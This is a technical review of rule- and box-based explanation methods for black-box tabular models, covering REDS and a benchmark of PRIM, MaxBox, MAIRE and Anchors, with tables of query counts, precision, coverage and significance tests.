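The preprint reports that REDS reduces simulation runs by about 75% on average. Across 33 test models, REDS with 400 runs gave results comparable to those of conventional methods with 1,600. The published version gives a range of 50% to 75%, depending on the quality measure, and adds a stronger baseline in which cross-validation selects PRIM's peeling fraction. The table shows averages over the 33 models, with boosted trees as the substitute. Overlap is the volume shared by two boxes from different datasets, divided by their combined volume.

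| Simulation runs | Precision, PRIM with α = 0.05 (%) | Precision, tuned PRIM (%) | Precision, REDS (%) | Overlap, tuned PRIM (%) | Overlap, REDS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 86.4 | 45.2 | 51.3 |
| 400 | 81.1 | 85.9 | 92.6 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 800 | 87.1 | 90.5 | 95.3 | 49.0 | 55.8 |

REDS achieved higher precision with 400 runs than tuned PRIM did with 800, so it needed at most half as many runs to match PRIM's precision. On overlap, REDS with 200 runs beat tuned PRIM with 800, so it needed at most a quarter as many. At 400 runs, tuning PRIM closed about two fifths of its precision gap with REDS, so part of the advantage in the preprint came from comparing REDS with an untuned PRIM.

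The improvement was generally larger for models with more inputs. With 400 runs, REDS also restricted an average of only 0.1 inputs that had no effect on the outcome, compared with 0.3 for tuned PRIM and 2.8 for PRIM at its default setting. But training the substitute takes time. Arzamasov and Böhm estimate that with 400 runs, REDS is faster overall only if each run takes more than about two seconds.

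The same idea could reduce the number of queries needed to explain a remote black-box model. A bank could use 400 queries to train a substitute that predicts default probabilities, then use the substitute for both the scans and the labels for every customer. Explaining a thousand customers would then take no further queries except those for the customers' own predictions. The experiments with REDS tested only global searches, so they do not show how well this would work for individual customers.

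The main risk is that the box describes the substitute, not the original model. A box that is pure under the substitute can still contain many points where the original model disagrees. Labelling more points with the substitute does not reduce this risk, because it only places the box's edges closer to where the substitute's predictions change. Dandl and colleagues similarly object that explanations based on surrogate trees are reliable only if the tree reproduces the original model well.

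The choice of substitute made a clear difference in the published tests. With 800 runs and a support vector machine as the substitute, REDS scored 45.9 on a combined measure of precision and recall. PRIM scored 46.3 without tuning and 48.7 with it, so the substitute made the results worse. A user should keep some queries to test the finished box on the original model, because that test is valid however poor the substitute is.

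## The direct benchmark of Anchors, PRIM, MaxBox and MAIRE

Dandl and colleagues ran their local versions of PRIM, MaxBox and MAIRE on the same 120 predictions, with Anchors as the baseline.

### Data, models and settings

The benchmark used six public datasets from the OpenML platform.

| Dataset | Rows | Numeric features | Categorical features | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0 | two classes |
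| tic_tac_toe | 958 | 0 | 9 | two classes |
| cmc (contraceptive choice) | 1,473 | 2 | 7 | three classes |
| vehicle | 846 | 18 | 0 | four classes |
| no2 (air pollution) | 500 | 7 | 0 | number |
| plasma_retinol | 315 | 10 | 3 | number |

On each dataset, the researchers trained a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer, and a linear or logistic model. A fourth, artificial model predicts 1 inside the decision-tree leaf that contains the explained instance and 0 everywhere else, so the best box for it is that leaf. They explained each model's predictions for five randomly chosen rows per dataset, which gives the 120 predictions.

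The researchers ran every method in four settings, using either the training rows or new points drawn uniformly from the largest local box, each with and without the repair step afterwards. They drew twice as many new points as there were training rows. For Anchors, they required a precision of 1 and used 20 quantile bins per numeric feature. Generating all the boxes took 63 hours spread over 20 processors.

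The researchers scored each box on the training rows and on 1,000 new points from the largest local box. Coverage on the new points is a share of that largest box, not of the whole input space. They also calculated coverage using only "connected" points, those that can be reached from x' along a path where the prediction stays in the target interval. This version ignores points whose predictions are in the interval but that no pure box around x' could contain.

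### Queries

The table shows the average number of queries per explanation.

| Method | Training rows | Training rows, with repair | New points | New points, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM | 184 | 46,070 | 1,621 | 42,958 |
| MaxBox | 184 | 55,769 | 1,621 | 37,627 |
| MAIRE | 184 | 68,126 | 1,621 | 92,976 |
| Anchors | 26,402 | 94,448 | 77,818 | 129,276 |

Without repair, Anchors made 143 times as many queries as the other methods on training rows and 48 times as many on new points. PRIM, MaxBox and MAIRE all made the same number of queries because each queries the model once per point.

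The counts almost certainly leave out the one-feature scan that finds the largest local box. The six datasets have 810 rows on average, and twice that is 1,620, which leaves one query, probably for x' itself, and none for the scan. With 100 grid values per numeric feature, the scan would add at most about 750 queries on average. PRIM's total on training rows could then be five times the published figure, but Anchors would still need about 28 times as many queries as PRIM.

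The repair step reduces the gap much more. A repaired PRIM box took about half as many queries as a repaired anchor on training rows, and a third as many on new points. More than 99% of the queries for a repaired PRIM box on training rows came from the repair, and an unrepaired anchor took fewer queries there than a repaired PRIM box. A user who wants to save queries therefore has to decide whether to repair the box, as well as which search to use.

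### Coverage and precision

When the searches used training rows and no repair, PRIM's boxes had the largest average coverage, but they contained new points with predictions outside the target interval. MaxBox had the highest precision on both training rows and new points.

PRIM covered more than MaxBox, even though MaxBox uses an exact search to find the pure box with the most labelled points. The difference in coverage was significant only on new points. PRIM probably leaves the edges of its box farther out in the gaps between training rows, where only some of the extra space has the same label as x'.

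MAIRE's boxes had a precision below 1 even on the training rows. In *Causality Concepts in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the final article, Dandl (2023) attributes this to the optimiser, which ignores the limits of the largest local box. The search has labels only for points within those limits, so a box that extends beyond them can include unchecked rows with a different label.

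Dandl and colleagues also measured how often a box was maximal, meaning that it could not grow and stay pure.

| Method | Points used in the search | Maximal on training rows | Maximal on new points | On training rows, with repair | On new points, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM | training rows | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| MaxBox | training rows | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| MAIRE | training rows | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
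| Anchors | training rows | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| PRIM | new points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| MaxBox | new points | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| MAIRE | new points | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Anchors | new points | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

No method was best throughout. Before repair, Anchors had a higher rate than MAIRE in every comparison. MaxBox's rate fell from 0.60 on training rows to 0.06 on new points, so boxes that looked as large as possible on a few hundred rows could usually still be enlarged.

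Taken literally, the definition of a maximal box also includes any box that already contains a disagreeing point, because adding points cannot bring its precision back to 1. If the benchmark applied the definition this way, the rates are biased toward impure boxes, and MaxBox's 0.06 may partly reflect its high precision.

Using new points in the search slightly improved average coverage, precision and maximality on new points, but not on training rows. The new points were uniformly distributed and also about nine times as numerous as the training rows in the largest local box, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

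Repair narrowed the differences between the methods. Afterwards, their maximality rates on new points were all between 0.35 and 0.43, so more than half of the repaired boxes could still be enlarged. Dandl and colleagues write that repair increased coverage and precision for all methods, but the significance tests in their preprint only partly support this for PRIM. When PRIM had searched training rows, repair significantly raised its precision on new points, but the one-sided test for an increase in coverage gave a p-value of 1. Coverage therefore probably fell, as expected if repair removed the parts of oversized boxes where the model's predictions disagreed.

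### Whether all three methods beat Anchors

Dandl and colleagues conclude that PRIM, MaxBox and MAIRE all outperformed Anchors on coverage and precision. They present the scores as box plots, so the p-values in the preprint are the most exact evidence for this claim. The preprint has the same query counts and maximality rates as the final article.

The researchers used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks the scores of two methods together and checks whether one tends to rank higher. They compared six pairs of methods on six measures, for 36 comparisons in total. To limit false positives, they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. The table shows the comparisons with Anchors for searches on training rows without repair.

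| Measure | PRIM and Anchors | MaxBox and Anchors | MAIRE and Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, training rows | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.473 |
| Coverage, new points | < 0.001 | 0.044 | < 0.001 |
| Coverage, connected training rows | < 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.127 |
| Coverage, connected new points | 0.059 | 0.035 | < 0.001 |
| Precision, training rows | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Precision, new points | 0.042 | < 0.001 | 0.004 |

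None of the three methods differed significantly from Anchors in coverage on training rows. On new points, PRIM had significantly higher coverage than Anchors, but its precision was not significantly different after the correction. MaxBox had significantly higher precision than Anchors on new points, with no significant difference in coverage.

The significant results for precision on training rows say little about PRIM and MaxBox, whose boxes are pure on those rows by design.

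For MAIRE, the test shows only that the scores differ, not which method's are higher, so the p-values do not establish even an advantage in coverage. MAIRE's low maximality rates suggest that many of its boxes could have been larger.

The rank-sum test treats the two sets of scores as independent, although every method explained the same 120 predictions. A paired test would compare the methods prediction by prediction and could detect smaller differences, so a high p-value here doesn't show that two methods perform equally well. The 120 predictions also come from only 30 rows in six datasets. Results for the same row or dataset are likely to be similar, so even a very low p-value is weak evidence about other datasets.

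The claim that all three methods beat Anchors is therefore too broad. The tests support the claims that PRIM finds larger boxes than Anchors and that MaxBox finds more precise ones, both measured on new points. The advantage over Anchors in the number of queries is much clearer, at least without repair.

### How fair the benchmark was to Anchors

The benchmark requires a precision of 1, while Anchors is usually run with a target of 0.95. With a target of 1, a single disagreeing row rules out a candidate. A rule with a true precision of 0.99 has only a 37% chance of agreeing on 100 draws in a row, and each failure leads to a longer, narrower rule.

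The precision target of 1 was stricter for Anchors than for PRIM and MaxBox, which had to meet it only on a fixed set of points. When those points were training rows, there were fewer than 200 of them on average. Anchors draws thousands of altered rows, so it finds more of the rare cases where the model's prediction differs from its prediction for the explained row, and it has to exclude them.

The 20 bins put Anchors at a further disadvantage, but how they did so depends on the implementation. If it used one-sided thresholds, Anchors would have had 342 conditions to choose from in the first round on the vehicle data, compared with 54 for quartile bins. The average across the six datasets would have been 146 conditions instead of 26, which could explain much of the query count. If each condition instead restricted a feature to a single bin, the boxes were very narrow. Deciles did worse than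 quartiles in the tests by Delaunay and colleagues, so using 20 bins probably did not favour Anchors.

The bins cannot explain the results on tic_tac_toe, which has no numeric features. Anchors is at a disadvantage there because its rules cannot allow two of a square's three values, a limitation of the method itself.

The artificial leaf model, which accounts for 30 of the 120 predictions, favours the three adapted searches. Their one-feature scan completes most of the search when the region is itself a box, and the standard version of Anchors has no such scan.

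The benchmark also covers only small datasets, all with fewer than 1,500 rows and at most 18 features. Some of the models were poor. On plasma_retinol, the neural network's mean squared error was more than six times that of the random forest. Dandl and colleagues consider this acceptable because a box should describe the model, even an inaccurate one. That is reasonable, but the searches might rank differently on models that people would actually use. Dandl and colleagues also leave open how the results depend on the methods' settings, the number of sampled points and small changes in x', and whether people find the boxes useful.

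The design still has important strengths. The four methods' coverage is comparable only because they all explained the same predictions with the same target interval and required precision. Scoring the boxes on new points revealed disagreements that did not appear on the training rows. The researchers also applied the same repair to every method and counted queries instead of measuring running time, which depends on how well each method is programmed. Dandl lists a public repository with code for repeating the study.

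A second run with a target of 0.95 would have shown how much the strict target affected Anchors. PRIM and MAIRE could easily stop at that level, but MaxBox would need a different search because it allows no disagreeing points.

### Later comparisons

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated this benchmark. Three later studies compare related methods, but none runs Anchors against PRIM, MaxBox or MAIRE.

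The closest work is by Havasi and colleagues, who built a new box search around MaxBox. It first finds the range over which each feature can vary alone, then combines features into larger groups and uses MaxBox to find a box for each group. The ranges from the smaller groups limit the search for the larger ones. The method looks for where a simple surrogate model matches a random forest, not where the prediction stays the same.

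They compared it with a greedy method that starts with a small box around x' and extends its sides step by step. Both methods had to pass a test for a precision of 0.99. The table shows averages over 20 explained rows per dataset, with a linear surrogate. The diabetes dataset is different from the one in the 2023 benchmark. Because volumes in many dimensions are hard to picture, the third column converts the difference in volume into an average difference in side length.

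| Dataset | Features | Side length relative to the greedy box | Queries, greedy box | Queries, MaxBox-based search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 1.4× | 187,000 | 16,000 |
| diabetes | 10 | 2.7× | 498,000 | 52,000 |
| boston | 13 | 2.8× | 678,000 | 75,000 |
| wine | 13 | 1.9× | 688,000 | 70,000 |
| cancer | 30 | 3.1× | 1,700,000 | 245,000 |

The MaxBox-based search found larger boxes than the greedy method and used far fewer queries. The greedy method can get stuck at a small box that it can't expand. On an artificial dataset with ten features, the MaxBox-based boxes captured an average of 53% of the cluster of points around x', compared with 14% for the greedy boxes.

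Havasi and colleagues say they chose their baselines because the most closely related methods work only on categorical data. That reason does not apply to MAIRE, which Sharma and colleagues designed for numeric features, or to PRIM. The results therefore show that Havasi and colleagues' search beats a simple greedy one, but not that it beats the methods in the 2023 benchmark.

Even an efficient search needed between 16,000 and 245,000 queries to find a large box and test it at a precision of 0.99. The tasks differ, so these figures are not directly comparable with the benchmark's, but PRIM's 184 queries in the benchmark included no independent test of the box.

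Havasi and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of queries any such search needs. In the worst case, coming within a given factor of the largest pure box takes an average of at least half as many queries as there are ways to choose half of the features. That is 126 queries for 10 features, about 24,000 for 18, and about 78 million for 30. Real models may be much easier, but the result is a reason not to assume that PRIM's low query count would be enough on tables with more features.

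The other two studies compare Anchors with methods that take rules from decision trees. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) ran Anchors with its usual precision target of 0.95, and all the anchors exceeded it. The study's own method, which selects rules from the trees inside a model, had a precision between 0.8 and 0.9 on most datasets for random forests and for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model. Anchors was more precise in most of these cases. Anchors' coverage was relatively high for single trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM. Anchors can therefore be a strong competitor at its usual setting, although this study did not compare it with a box search.

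The tree-based tool in *ReasonX* produced rules with higher average precision and coverage than anchors, and it was about 10 to 100 times faster. Anchors produced shorter rules. The study attributes the speed difference to the repeated queries that Anchors makes for every explanation, whereas the surrogate tree provides a fixed set of rules to reuse.
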